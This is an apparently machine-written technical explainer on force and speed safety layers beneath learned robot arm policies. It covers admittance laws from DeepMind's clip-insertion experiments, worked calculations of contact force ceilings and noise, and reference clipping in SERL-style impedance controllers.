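# Safety layers for learned robot controllers: limiting force and speed with impedance control

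## Why a learning robot needs a layer between its policy and its motors

A safety layer is a fixed controller between a learned program and the robot's motors. The learned program outputs a motion a few times a second. The safety layer checks this motion against the robot's current speed and the forces on the robot, changes it if necessary, and sends the result to the motors. Engineers mostly use safety layers when a robot has to touch things, for example to fit a plug into a socket, polish a surface or open a door. In such work, an error of a fraction of a millimetre can break the part or the robot, and a robot that learns by trial and error makes many errors.

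### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, used it at DeepMind to teach a robot arm to push a flexible plastic clip into its housing, and their task illustrates the field's basic terms. Several times a second the program took in an observation: the position, velocity and torque of each joint, and where the clip was relative to the housing. The *policy* is the function that turned this observation into an *action*, here a velocity for each joint. The *reward* was 10 when the clip came within a small tolerance of its place and 0 at every other moment. One attempt at the task is an *episode*. While the policy is still changing, researchers speak of the program as an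 *agent*, and its goal is a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent that always took the action with the best record so far would never find a better one, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the clip experiment the agent did this by adding a random number to each action:

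a = π(s) + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution

where π(s) is the policy's output in state s. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the clip is hanging in open air or jammed against the edge of its housing.

The policy output velocities for the arm's seven joints, but motors produce torques, so a second program had to convert one into the other. A joint's velocity is how fast it turns, in radians per second, and its torque is the twisting effort at the joint, in newton-metres. The program runs a control loop that measures the joint, compares the measurement with the command, corrects the motor, and repeats. The loop's control rate is the number of passes it makes per second, in hertz. Loops close to the motors usually run far faster than a neural-network policy. In the clip experiment, the loop ran at 1,000 hertz and the policy at 5 hertz.

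### What changes at contact

In free motion, when the robot's hand touches nothing, a position error of a millimetre leaves the hand a millimetre from where it should be. During contact, the same error produces a force that depends on stiffness, the force per unit of displacement, measured in newtons per metre. *Introduction to Baxter and Sawyer*, a set of university course notes on two robots built to work around people, gives the example of someone dragging a steel rod along a wall, guided by a position reading that is wrong by a thousandth of an inch. The rod's tip already touches the wall, but the controller keeps pushing to cover the last thousandth, and the steel or the wall must deform for the tip to move that far. If the two together have a stiffness of ten million newtons per metre, the force is about 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-kilogram sack. With a spring of 1,000 newtons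 per metre between the hand and the rod, the same error produces about 0.025 newtons.

A spring alone would leave the hand bouncing. Damping resists movement in proportion to its speed, which removes energy from the bounce. The damping coefficient is the resisting force per unit of velocity, in newton-seconds per metre. Much of the engineering of contact consists of choosing the spring's stiffness and the damping coefficient.

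Villani and De Schutter (2007) explain in their handbook chapter *Force Control* why an ordinary motion controller does badly in contact. When the surface pushes the hand off its planned path, the controller treats the deviation as an error and pushes harder to remove it. The surface pushes back harder in turn, and the force climbs until the motors reach their limit or something breaks. Stiffer surfaces and more accurate position control both make this more likely, so a controller that is excellent in free motion can be the worst choice for contact. Careful planning only partly solves the problem, because a robot that mates two parts by position alone must place them about ten times more accurately than the parts' own mechanical tolerance (Villani and De Schutter, 2007).

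The usual remedy is compliance, which means that the robot gives way when something pushes it. A designer can build compliance into the hardware with springs or rubber. These react faster than any computer, but Villani and De Schutter point out that such parts cannot guarantee that high forces never occur, because they don't measure force. A designer can also produce compliance in software, by measuring the contact force and changing the motion in response. Software can be adjusted for each task, but feedback acts only after an error has happened, so Villani and De Schutter recommend using some physical compliance as well.

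A robot can measure contact force in two ways. The older method, and the more common one at the time of their chapter, uses a sensor at the wrist that measures three forces and three torques. The control program has to correct these readings for the weight and inertia of any tool beyond the sensor. The second method measures the torque at every joint and subtracts the torque due to gravity and the arm's own motion, which leaves the torque due to external force. The Sawyer arm in the clip experiment suits this method because each joint has a spring between gearbox and link, and the spring's displacement gives the torque. Joint torques also register a knock on the elbow, which a wrist sensor misses. However, this method needs a good model of the arm, because any error in the estimate of gravity is mistaken for an external force.

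### Why exploration does damage in contact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems in machine learning, includes safe exploration. An agent explores by taking actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and common exploration methods choose actions at random or favour untried ones, without accounting for danger. This may only lose the agent a life in a video game, but when a robot arm is pressed against a rigid socket, a random change in the command changes the contact force, and a stiffer socket makes that change larger.

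A learning agent is penalised for excessive force only after applying it, and may need many such penalties before its behaviour changes, so the penalties come too late to prevent damage. Simple monitoring has the same weakness. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a stiff industrial arm whose controller treats every contact as a disturbance. Before each motion, their program checked that the arm could reach the target and that no joint would exceed its speed limit. It also ended the episode if the contact force left a set range, but they noted that this last check was purely reactive. It acted only after the collision, when the part might already have cracked.

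The best recent figures on breakage come from Voigt and Haddadin (2026). In *Models Matter*, they used two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, to train 22 real arms by trial and error. Each arm had a different insertion task, with objects such as plugs, keys and socket wrenches and clearances of a millimetre or less. In the most destructive setting that they tested on all 22 tasks, the policy commanded forces directly, scaled up so that the parts would go in. SAC damaged or destroyed 26 objects and PPO 31, in 33,000 attempts each. That is a little under one object per thousand attempts, or one for every two learning runs, since each run took 500 attempts. Another setting broke so many parts in early use that they did not run it across the whole benchmark.

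The same study offers some evidence for putting a layer beneath the policy. In other runs, the same algorithms commanded velocities, and an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a chosen spring and damper, turned those velocities into torques. None of these runs reached the damage counts of the runs that commanded forces. A third system, which Voigt and Haddadin call the Tactile Skill, caused no damage beyond normal wear, and they attribute this to its impedance control. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of impedance control, because the Tactile Skill also replaced the neural network with 33 adjustable numbers and a fixed sequence of approach, contact and insertion, which left it far less freedom to make damaging movements.

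Broken parts also interfere with learning. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a paper on industrial assembly, adds that large contact forces cut episodes short and skew the agent's training data. It therefore places a deterministic force limit beneath the policy and tightens that limit once the robot touches something.

Hard-coded protection of this sort works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the policy and gains height whenever the ground is too near. A power grid doesn't meet that condition, but an arm pushing a clip into a hole very nearly does, because it can fail by pressing too hard or moving too fast, and force and speed are both measurable.

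### Limits on speed and position alone

The idea of putting a compliant controller beneath a learned policy predates deep learning. Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, trace it to work by Gullapalli and others in the early 1990s, in which a small neural network sent position targets to an admittance controller, which converts measured force into motion. When researchers began using deep reinforcement learning on real robot arms in the mid-2010s, however, the first protections were mostly geometric.

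Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, taught seven-jointed arms to pull open a door without human demonstrations. Two robots learning together needed about two and a half hours to learn a policy that opened the door in 20 trials out of 20. To keep exploration within bounds, Gu and colleagues capped the velocity the policy could command at each joint and set strict limits on each joint's position. They also defined a sphere around the region where the hand should work. If a command would have moved the hand outside the sphere, the program projected the velocity onto the sphere's surface and added a small correction towards the centre.

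These rules were enough for tasks without contact. For tasks with contact, Gu and colleagues wrote that "additional heuristics were required for safety", because none of the rules limits force. A hand can stay inside its sphere, move slowly, keep every joint within its range, and still press on a door frame hard enough to break something. Tightening the rules does not help much, and it reduces performance. On a reaching task, real robots did worse than simulated ones because they had slower movements, narrower joint limits and harder targets.

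### The clip experiment

A 2017 experiment at DeepMind included force in the rule. Vecerik and colleagues used a Sawyer, a single arm from Rethink Robotics, and fastened a nylon clip rigidly to its gripper with a 3D-printed mount. The housing was fixed to a table, and the program received its position. Sawyer has built-in limits on acceleration, torque and position, but the manufacturer sets these for the arm in general, and a nylon clip can fail long before the arm is in danger.

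The paper was mainly about the reward, and safety was a side issue. A reward given only on success is easy to define but hard to learn from, because an agent moving at random almost never succeeds. The common alternative is a shaped reward, which rises as the clip nears its goal but takes careful tuning. In early trials with a plain distance-to-goal reward, the agent pressed the plug against the outside of the socket and stayed there. Vecerik and colleagues used human demonstrations instead. A person guided one arm by hand while a second arm copied the motion and did the task, so the person's grip did not disturb the forces on the second arm. They collected 100 demonstrations per task, each about 25 steps or five seconds long, for a total of 10 to 15 minutes of robot time.

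Their algorithm, DDPGfD, extended DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the reward that will follow. DDPGfD placed the demonstrations in the agent's memory before training and never deleted them. Demonstrations make exploration less erratic because the agent starts with examples of success, but DDPGfD still added random noise to every action on the real arm.

On the real robot, DDPGfD with the simple success-only reward learned faster than plain DDPG with the shaped one, but that comparison is based on two runs. The paper's stronger statistical evidence comes from simulation, where DDPGfD also performed better, with 64 trials for each method on each of four insertion tasks.

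Vecerik and colleagues describe the safety layer in a short appendix of one formula and a few sentences. They had to make sure the agent would not apply excessive force, so they built an intermediate impedance controller that changes the agent's velocity command according to external force and then limits the result. The appendix gives no peak forces, and the paper reports no run without the layer, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn the task through such a layer but not how much damage the layer prevented. Building the layer evidently took some effort. Vecerik and colleagues wrote of the 2018 successor that much of the effort had gone into the robot's surroundings rather than the algorithm, including several components for handling contact safely, and that the method still depended on a carefully engineered compliance controller.

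The designer of such a layer has to decide how measured force should change the velocity command, how to limit the resulting speed, and at what rate the policy and the layer should each run. The appendix covers each of these in a line or two.

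## How measured force changes the commanded velocity

The safety layer in the clip experiment measures the external force on the arm and changes the agent's velocity command in proportion to it. The arm slows down when the housing pushes back against the clip, and if the housing pushes hard enough, the arm stops but keeps pressing. By the standard definitions, this layer is an admittance controller, although Vecerik and colleagues called it an impedance controller. The distinction matters because the two kinds of controller need different measurements and fail in different ways.

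### Impedance and admittance

The definitions of impedance and admittance used here come from Hogan's three-part 1985 paper, *Impedance Control*. A robot cannot choose both the force and the motion at a point of contact. It can choose one, and the object it touches determines the other. In any one direction, a physical system is therefore either an impedance, which produces force in response to motion, or an admittance, which produces motion in response to force. A spring is naturally an impedance because compressing it produces a force, and a loose block is naturally an admittance because pushing it makes it move.

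*Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) formally defines mechanical impedance as the rule that gives the force at a point, over time, from the velocity at the same point. Mechanical admittance is the rule that gives the velocity from the force. For a damper with coefficient b, the impedance is F = b·v, and the admittance is the same equation solved for velocity, v = F/b. Every linear system can be written in both forms, but some nonlinear ones cannot. Hogan's example is dry friction: the sliding velocity determines the friction force, but not the reverse.

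A designer can program a robot arm with either an impedance controller or an admittance controller. An impedance controller measures how far the arm has strayed from its planned motion and commands motor torques that pull it back, as a spring and damper would. The simplest version needs no force sensor. An admittance controller measures the external force, calculates how the arm should move in response, and sends that motion to a fast inner loop that drives the motors.

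Hogan argued that a robot should be an impedance. When two objects touch, one has to accept force (the admittance) and the other has to accept motion (the impedance). A robot can always push on a fixed surface but cannot always move it, so the surface must be the admittance and the robot the impedance. Some earlier researchers had preferred to "command a position or velocity and look at feedback forces", which Hogan said might reasonably be called admittance control. The layer in the clip experiment uses this approach.

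Admittance control is often easier to use on real arms. Most have heavy links, and their gears multiply the motors' inertia, which can then far exceed that of the links. Hogan and Buerger explain that such an arm is hard to make behave like a light spring, but it already responds to force by moving, as a mass does. Many makers of collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, also block direct torque commands because these would bypass the robot's own safety filters, according to *Learning for contact-rich tasks with cobots* (Cruz-Oliver, 2024), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich. An engineer who wants such an arm to behave softly has to use velocity commands.

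Ordinary motion control and pure force control lie at opposite ends of this scale. A perfect motion controller has zero admittance, so external force doesn't change its movement. A perfect force controller has zero impedance, so it applies the same force however the hand moves. Pure force control could limit the force on a fragile part, but a hand in open air has nothing to push against. *Reinforcement Learning on Variable Impedance Controller for High-Precision Robotic Assembly* (Luo, Solowjow and colleagues, 2019) describes training a Sawyer arm to assemble gears. Because a force command alone would make the arm accelerate continuously through free space, Luo and colleagues added a weak position controller. The layer in the clip experiment doesn't have this problem, because the arm moves at the commanded velocity when there is no external force.

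The layer responds to every force, however small, and lets the agent keep working during contact. A collision stop, such as the force check that ended episodes in the experiments of Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, instead halts the robot when the force passes a threshold. This is awkward for insertion, where the robot has to push. A low threshold ends most attempts, and a high one permits damaging forces. An arm that halts and holds its position also keeps pressing with whatever force it has built up.

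### The law of 2017 and its successor

The appendix to the 2017 paper gives the law as

u_control = k_a·u_agent + k_f·f_applied

Here u_agent is the agent's velocity command, f_applied is the external force on the robot, and u_control is the velocity that the layer sends to the arm. The constants k_a and k_f set the weight of each term, and the paper does not give their values.

In the simple case of a hand that moves along a single line, with velocity in metres per second and force in newtons, k_a has no units and k_f is in metres per second per newton. If k_f is 0.0025, each newton of external force changes the hand's velocity by 2.5 millimetres per second. A person pushing the arm feels a damping of 1/k_f, which here is 400 newton-seconds per metre. The real agent commanded each joint separately, so velocities were in radians per second, torques replaced forces, and k_f was in radians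 per second per newton-metre.

A force is positive if it pushes the hand in the direction of positive velocity. If the clip is moving in that direction when it meets the housing, the housing pushes back, so f_applied becomes negative and u_control falls.

Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler version:

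v = v_a − σ·τ

Here v_a is the agent's joint velocity command, σ is the compliance parameter, and τ is the torque at each joint after subtracting gravity. For the minus sign to slow the arm at contact, τ must be the torque the arm exerts on its surroundings, not the equal and opposite torque they exert on it. The two laws are the same when k_a = 1 and k_f = σ. Both take force as input and output velocity, which makes them admittance laws, and the 2018 paper calls its version an "admittance layer".

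Neither paper invented the law. Villani and De Schutter describe a robot that has a fast inner velocity loop and an outer controller that makes it behave like a spring and damper. If the designer removes the spring, the remaining behaviour is

K_D·(v_d − v) = h

where v_d is the desired velocity, v the actual one, h the force that the hand exerts, and K_D the damping. Solving for v gives the 2018 law, with σ equal to 1/K_D. Villani and De Schutter call this damping control. They also note that the robotics literature often uses "impedance control" and "admittance control" for the same scheme, so the name in the 2017 appendix was loose but not unusual.

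Cruz-Oliver's thesis also uses "impedance control" for a controller that measures force and commands velocity, but this controller is more elaborate. A spring-and-damper formula first turns the gap between the reference pose and the actual pose into a desired force. The controller then sets an acceleration proportional to the difference between the desired and measured forces, and adds up the accelerations over time to get a velocity. Because the formula includes a spring, the arm returns to its reference after a push, unlike an arm under the 2017 law. However, the controller has 25 parameters, and Cruz-Oliver found such controllers so hard to tune that the thesis uses an optimisation program to tune them.

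### Pressing on a surface

A short calculation shows how much force the 2017 law allows. Suppose the hand moves towards a surface of stiffness K under a constant velocity command u, and that the inner loop carries out every velocity exactly. Let x be the distance that the hand has moved since first touching the surface, and F the force with which it presses. Then

F = K·x

dx/dt = k_a·u − k_f·F

The second line is the 2017 law, with a minus sign because the surface pushes back on the hand. Together the two lines give

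dF/dt = K·(k_a·u − k_f·F)

and, since the force starts at zero,

F(t) = (k_a·u/k_f)·(1 − e^(−t/T)), where T = 1/(k_f·K)

The contact force rises quickly at first and then levels off at k_a·u/k_f, where the force term cancels the velocity command and the hand comes to rest. The force reaches 63% of this final value after one time constant T and 95% after three.

With a velocity command of 0.05 metres per second, k_a of 1 and k_f of 0.0025 metres per second per newton, the hand presses on a fairly hard surface (stiffness 50,000 newtons per metre) with a steady force of 0.05/0.0025 = 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The time constant is 1/(0.0025 × 50,000) seconds, or 8 milliseconds, and the hand stops 0.4 millimetres past the point of first touch. Without the layer, the same command would raise the force by 2,500 newtons every second. The agent in the clip experiment issued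 a new command only every 200 milliseconds, so the force would have reached 500 newtons before the next command, unless the motors failed or the part broke first.

The formula for the steady force does not include the surface's stiffness, so the hand settles at 20 newtons against foam or steel. This is useful because designers seldom know how stiff a contact will be. Stiffness does affect how quickly the force builds. Against a foam pad of 1,000 newtons per metre, the time constant is 0.4 seconds, and the force reaches only about 8 newtons before the agent's next command. Against a surface much stiffer than 50,000 newtons per metre, the time constant can be shorter than the interval between the layer's own updates, and the formula no longer holds.

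Engineers need to check the sign of the force reading, because with the wrong sign, the housing's push would speed up the clip instead of slowing it. The force would then multiply by about 2.7 every 8 milliseconds until the motors reached their limit.

### Commanding force through velocity

The agent's output sets the hand's velocity in open air and the force it applies once it is pressing on something. In the example, each centimetre per second of commanded velocity into the surface produces 4 newtons, so the agent commands 3 centimetres per second to press with 12 newtons. To let go, it commands a velocity away from the surface. The agent doesn't need a separate force output or a signal that contact has begun.

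The layer also makes exploration less dangerous. Suppose random noise adds 1 centimetre per second to the command while the hand is pressing on the surface. With the layer, the steady force rises by 4 newtons. Without it, the hand would move another 2 millimetres into the surface before the next command, which would add 100 newtons.

The largest steady force that the agent can produce is k_a·u_max/k_f, where u_max is the highest velocity that it can command. A speed cap of 5 centimetres per second therefore also limits the steady force to 20 newtons, but only if the cap applies to the agent's command before the layer adds the force term. If the designer caps only the final velocity and the agent commands 1 metre per second, the hand moves no faster than 5 centimetres per second but keeps pushing until the force term cancels the whole command, at 400 newtons. In the 2018 experiments, Vecerik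 and colleagues limited the agent's own actions, before the force term was added, to 0.1 radians per second at each joint.

A force ceiling can be too low for the task. If a clip takes 30 newtons to snap into its housing, an agent with a ceiling of 20 newtons cannot push it straight in, even with more training.

The ceiling applies only to the force at which the hand settles. The calculation leaves out the arm's mass, and a moving arm can briefly exert a force far above the steady value when it hits a surface. This is one reason to limit speed and acceleration as well. Cruz-Oliver found that correcting the force error worked well in free space and in stable contact but badly at the moment of impact. When the thesis's controller detects contact, it therefore switches to pure braking, which opposes the hand's current velocity, and then gradually returns to correcting the force error.

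The calculation also treats the arm as rigid. Real arms flex between the motors and the point of contact, and force feedback can turn this flexing into a growing vibration. Hogan and Buerger describe a robot made of two equal masses joined by a spring, with a motor driving the first mass and force measured at the second. With strong force feedback, this robot is stable when touching nothing but becomes unstable when it touches a spring as stiff as the one joining its masses. Their controller commands motor force, so its exact limits do not carry over to a law that commands velocity. Still, any layer that uses force feedback needs testing against stiff surfaces as well as in open air.

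### People, noise and misjudged weight

The layer responds to a force reading whatever its cause. With the constants from the example, if a person pushes the arm with 20 newtons while it is still in open air, it moves away at 5 centimetres per second and stops when the person lets go. If the agent is driving the arm towards the person at 5 centimetres per second, the same push stops it, and a push of 40 newtons makes it retreat. Cruz-Oliver notes that collaborative robots commonly use this kind of behaviour when a person teaches them a motion by hand.

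Because the law contains no spring, the arm stays where the person leaves it, and the agent has to bring it back. The agents trained in 2018 could do this. Vecerik and colleagues reported that the trained policies coped when people disturbed the robot or moved the socket during an attempt, although training had included neither.

Errors in the force reading also move the arm. Luo and colleagues estimated that the noise in Sawyer's wrist force reading had a standard deviation of 2 newtons in each of the two sideways directions and 0.5 newtons along the third axis. With k_f at 0.0025, a 2-newton error adds 5 millimetres per second to the hand's velocity, a tenth of the top speed in the example. If the errors are independent and the layer updates 1,000 times a second, they mostly cancel out and the hand wanders by only about 0.16 millimetres in a second, but errors that change more slowly do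 not cancel in this way.

A filter can smooth the noise, but it also delays the reading. In the example, the force initially rises by 2.5 newtons every millisecond, so a 4-millisecond delay lets about 10 newtons build up before the safety layer starts to respond. For real sensors, Cruz-Oliver recommends a filter that adjusts how strongly it smooths. Noise can also disrupt the policy. Luo and colleagues found that feeding raw force readings into the first layer of their neural network produced random motions, so they filtered the readings and fed them in near the output.

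A wrong estimate of weight is worse than noise because the error always acts in the same direction. Suppose the robot holds a part that weighs half a kilogram more than its program assumes. The controller treats the extra 4.9 newtons as a downward pull, so the hand sinks at about 12 millimetres per second, or 2.5 millimetres between one agent command and the next. The agent can hold the hand still by commanding 12 millimetres per second upwards, but this uses a quarter of its speed range. When the hand presses down on a surface, the same error raises the force ceiling from 20 newtons to about 25.

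The payload's inertia also causes errors whenever the arm accelerates. Cruz-Oliver's controller subtracts both the weight and the inertial force, using the payload's known mass and the arm's measured motion. Compensation was easier in the 2017 experiment because the clip was permanently attached to the gripper. A robot that picks up and releases parts has to update its payload estimate each time.

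These errors limit how low the layer can keep the contact force. If a part tolerates only 5 newtons, the designer can either cut the speed cap to a quarter, which slows all free motion, or quadruple k_f, which makes the arm give way more easily to every force. Lowering k_a has the same effect as lowering the speed cap. The table compares the original settings with the two ways of reaching 5 newtons.

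| | Original settings | Lower speed cap | Higher k_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | 50 mm/s | 12.5 mm/s | 50 mm/s |
| k_f, in m/s per newton | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Force ceiling | 20 N | 5 N | 5 N |
| Time constant on the example surface | 8 ms | 8 ms | 2 ms |
| Jitter from 2 N of noise | 5 mm/s | 5 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
| Drift from a 0.5 kg error | 12 mm/s | 12 mm/s | 49 mm/s |
| Drift as a share of the speed cap | 25% | 98% | 98% |

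With either gentle setting, the agent needs almost its entire speed range to hold a misjudged part still. The fraction of the range it needs is the same in both cases because it depends only on the force error relative to the force ceiling. Changing the constants can't compensate for that error, so a designer who wants gentler contact has to measure force more accurately first. The higher k_f also shortens the time constant to 2 milliseconds, which leaves the layer less time to respond to hard contact.

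### Contact on the elbow

When the arm's elbow catches the edge of a table, a layer that relies on a wrist sensor passes the agent's command through unchanged, and the inner velocity loop pushes harder against the table. A layer that acts on the torque at each joint makes the arm give way to contact anywhere along its length. Vecerik and colleagues gave this as an advantage of their 2018 design. Working joint by joint also meant they didn't have to write a separate controller for the hand's motion.

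The force ceiling varies along the arm, however. If a single joint has the 2018 speed cap of 0.1 radians per second and σ is 0.01 radians per second per newton-metre, the joint settles at a torque of 0.1/0.01 = 10 newton-metres. At a hand half a metre from the joint, this torque produces 20 newtons, as in the earlier example. At 10 centimetres from the joint, it produces 100 newtons. That part of the arm moves more slowly, at 1 centimetre per second, but it can trap a cable or a finger with five times the force. A push directed at the joint's axis produces no torque there, so that joint doesn't yield to it.

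The two kinds of controller also respond differently to contact at the elbow. Hogan and Buerger describe a simple impedance controller that uses no force sensor and makes each joint behave like a spring and damper. Because the joints provide the softness, the arm gives way wherever something touches it, and in the ideal case it remains stable against any object that doesn't supply energy. An admittance layer depends on its force reading. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the layer passes on every command, and the robot becomes an ordinary velocity-controlled arm without warning.

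Villani and De Schutter point out that when the spring in impedance control is soft, joint friction can hold the arm well away from its target even in open air. An admittance controller avoids this by keeping the inner loop stiff and softening only the commanded motion, but the whole system is stable only if the inner loop responds faster than the outer one.

### Results from 2018

The 2018 experiments tested the law on two tasks harder than the original clip experiment: pushing a round peg into a hole with half a millimetre of clearance, and fitting a flexible two-pronged clip into its housing. At the start of each attempt, a motorised mount shifted the socket's opening by 2 to 4 centimetres. The agent found the socket with a camera in the robot's hand. As in 2017, it also received the joint torques, which gave it a direct measure of the contact the layer was responding to. An attempt lasted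 at most eight seconds and ended early if the hand moved too far from the work area or turned too much.

After 6,000 actions, or 20 minutes of interaction, the agents succeeded in 97% of peg attempts and 77% of clip attempts, averaged over four training runs for the peg and six for the clip. Each run took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, including resets and computing time. In runs of 30,000 actions, success with the clip rose to 98%. Agents that learned without the camera could still solve both tasks when the socket stayed in one place. With the clip, they felt for the opening by trying one prong and then the other. This method was slow and unreliable, and it depended on touching the housing repeatedly, the kind of contact the layer is meant to make safe.

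The results show that an agent can learn precise work through an admittance layer with a low speed cap, but how much the layer contributed is unclear because Vecerik and colleagues report no runs without it and no contact forces. They had hoped for a method that people without engineering training could use, and the compliance controller was one obstacle. The law takes one line, but someone still has to choose σ for the particular arm and part, and the paper does not give the value that worked.

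## Limiting force when the policy commands positions

The agents in the clip experiment commanded velocities, but many current policies command positions. San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, a paper on open-source robot controllers, describe the usual arrangement: the policy issues a new target about 5 to 10 times a second, and a faster controller turns it into joint torques. The target is often a *target pose*, which is a position and orientation for the hand. The controller is often an impedance controller like the one in *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on learning forceful tasks from demonstrations. Along a single line, it computes

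F = k_p·(x_d − x) − k_d·v

where x_d is the target, x is the hand's position, v is its velocity, k_p is the stiffness of the simulated spring and k_d is the damping.

When the hand is resting on a surface, v is zero, so the force is the stiffness multiplied by the distance to the target. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the target is 10 centimetres below the top of a hard table, the hand presses with 100 newtons. A slightly wrong estimate of the table's height or a random exploratory action can put the target there. Engineers also put the target beyond a surface on purpose, to press with a chosen force. In the experiments of *A Unified Fractal Impedance Control Framework* (2026), the target moved 100 millimetres past the face of a wall to produce an expected force of 20 newtons, which implies a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre.

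A softer spring reduces the force but makes the arm less accurate. If joint friction and errors in the gravity estimate amount to 4 newtons, the hand stops 4 millimetres short of its target at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and 40 millimetres short at 100. The policy could choose a soft spring only when it needs one, but *SHaRe-RL* points out that low stiffness alone doesn't limit the force, because the target can be arbitrarily far away.

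### Reference clipping

Reference clipping keeps the spring stiff but limits how far it can stretch. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, used it in a software package for reinforcement learning on real arms. The controller keeps the error e, the gap between the target and the hand, within a set distance Δ. If the policy's target is farther away than that, the controller uses a point at distance Δ instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept the method in HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL in which a person can take over and correct the robot during training. Both papers give the same bound on the force from the spring and damper:

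k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

where f is the controller's rate in hertz. An example script for the SERL controller, in the documentation of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, sets Δ to 5 millimetres in each direction. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the spring can then pull with at most 5 newtons, and the target 10 centimetres inside the table produces 5 newtons instead of 100. With a damping of 60 newton-seconds per metre and a rate of 1,000 hertz, the damper's part of the bound is 2 × 60 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 600 newtons.

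The second figure is very loose. It assumes the controller estimates how fast the error is changing by subtracting the previous error from the current one and multiplying by f. The error can change by at most 2Δ in a single pass, when it goes from one limit to the other. Here that means 10 millimetres in a millisecond, or 10 metres per second. A hand moving at 0.1 metres per second would produce a damping force of only 6 newtons.

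A sudden jump in the target can still produce a large force if the controller damps changes in the error. A jump from zero error to Δ gives 300 newtons for one millisecond. The SERL controller smooths the target before clipping it, which spreads the jump over many passes. A controller can also avoid the problem by damping the hand's measured velocity, as in the equation at the start of this section. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) lists the HIL-SERL controller in this form. The damping force then depends only on the hand's velocity and opposes its motion, so it weakens the push of a hand moving into a surface.

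Even the loose bound leaves out any extra force that the controller adds deliberately. It also limits only the force that the controller commands, and the arm's momentum can make the force at impact higher. If the controller clips each direction separately at 5 newtons, the combined force can still reach 8.7 newtons along the diagonal.

### Accuracy under a force ceiling

Because the spring's force ceiling is k_p·Δ, a designer can make the spring stiffer and keep the same ceiling by reducing Δ. A stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre with a Δ of 1 millimetre still gives a 5-newton ceiling, but 4 newtons of friction now leaves the hand only 0.8 millimetres from its target. In *SERL Franka Controllers*, the description that accompanies the controller's code, Luo and Xu say the controller's main benefit is high stiffness for accuracy without excess force in contact.

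San José Pro and colleagues adopted the method and measured the improvement in accuracy on a Franka arm. After a sudden change of target, their ordinary impedance controller came to rest 4.73 millimetres from the new target, and the clipped one 0.81 millimetres. The improvement comes from the stiffer spring that clipping makes acceptable, not from clipping alone. CRISP's documentation page, *Available controllers*, describes the clipped configuration as highly stiff. The figures come from a single set of controller settings, and San José Pro and colleagues caution that accuracy depends on these settings.

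As with the velocity law, a low force limit leaves little force for the task or to compensate for a misjudged weight. If friction takes 4 of the 5 newtons, only 1 newton is left to push a part into place.

### Why the clip belongs in the fast loop

A simpler design would limit the policy's actions to targets within Δ of the hand. Luo and colleagues rejected this for SERL because a delicate circuit board may need a Δ on the order of micrometres, and a policy restricted to such small steps would need an extremely long episode to reach the board.

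The values in use are larger. For the HIL-SERL controller, Johannsmeier and Narang list a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre and clips between 1.6 and 7.5 millimetres, depending on the direction. At that stiffness, a clip of 10 micrometres would limit the force to 0.03 newtons, which could hardly move the arm. The argument also holds for clips of a few millimetres. A policy that acts 10 times a second in steps of at most 1.6 millimetres moves the hand at no more than 16 millimetres per second, so it would need more than 6 seconds to cover 10 centimetres. An episode of HIL-SERL's memory-card task lasts at most 10 seconds.

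Clipping in the fast loop avoids most of this delay. The policy can command a target several centimetres away, and the controller recalculates the clipped target from the hand's current position on every pass. The clipped target therefore keeps moving ahead of the hand in open air, but stops when a surface stops the hand. In tests on a Franka arm, Luo and colleagues recorded the hand moving quickly to a distant target in free space, and the controller holding the target close to the hand on a hard surface.

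They also give a condition for clipping not to slow the arm in free space: M·Δ must be at least as large as the policy's biggest action, where M is the number of controller passes per action. With 100 passes and a Δ of 5 millimetres, this allows half a metre per action. That figure is far too optimistic for a controller that damps measured velocity, because it assumes that the hand can cover 5 millimetres in a millisecond. In free motion, the hand stops accelerating when the damping force equals the spring's ceiling, at a speed of

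k_p·Δ/k_d

With the values from the example, this is 5/60, or about 0.083 metres per second, and the hand covers at most 8.3 millimetres per action. A force clip therefore also limits speed, so lowering it to make contact gentler also slows the hand in open air.

### SERL's case against force sensors

Reference clipping needs only the hand's position, which the arm already measures precisely. Luo and colleagues considered using a force sensor instead, but argued that force sensors can be noisy and that suitable hardware is hard to obtain and calibrate. They also argued that even with a good reading and a known force limit, an engineer would still have to decide how the robot should move at the limit so that it respects the limit and the policy can still learn.

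The first argument is strong for a robot that handles fragile parts, since an error of a few newtons can exceed what the part tolerates. The second applies mainly to sensors that trigger a stop, since the velocity law already sets how the arm responds to force. SERL still included force and torque readings in its policy's observations. Errors in those readings might make the policy perform worse, but they would not change the spring's force limit.

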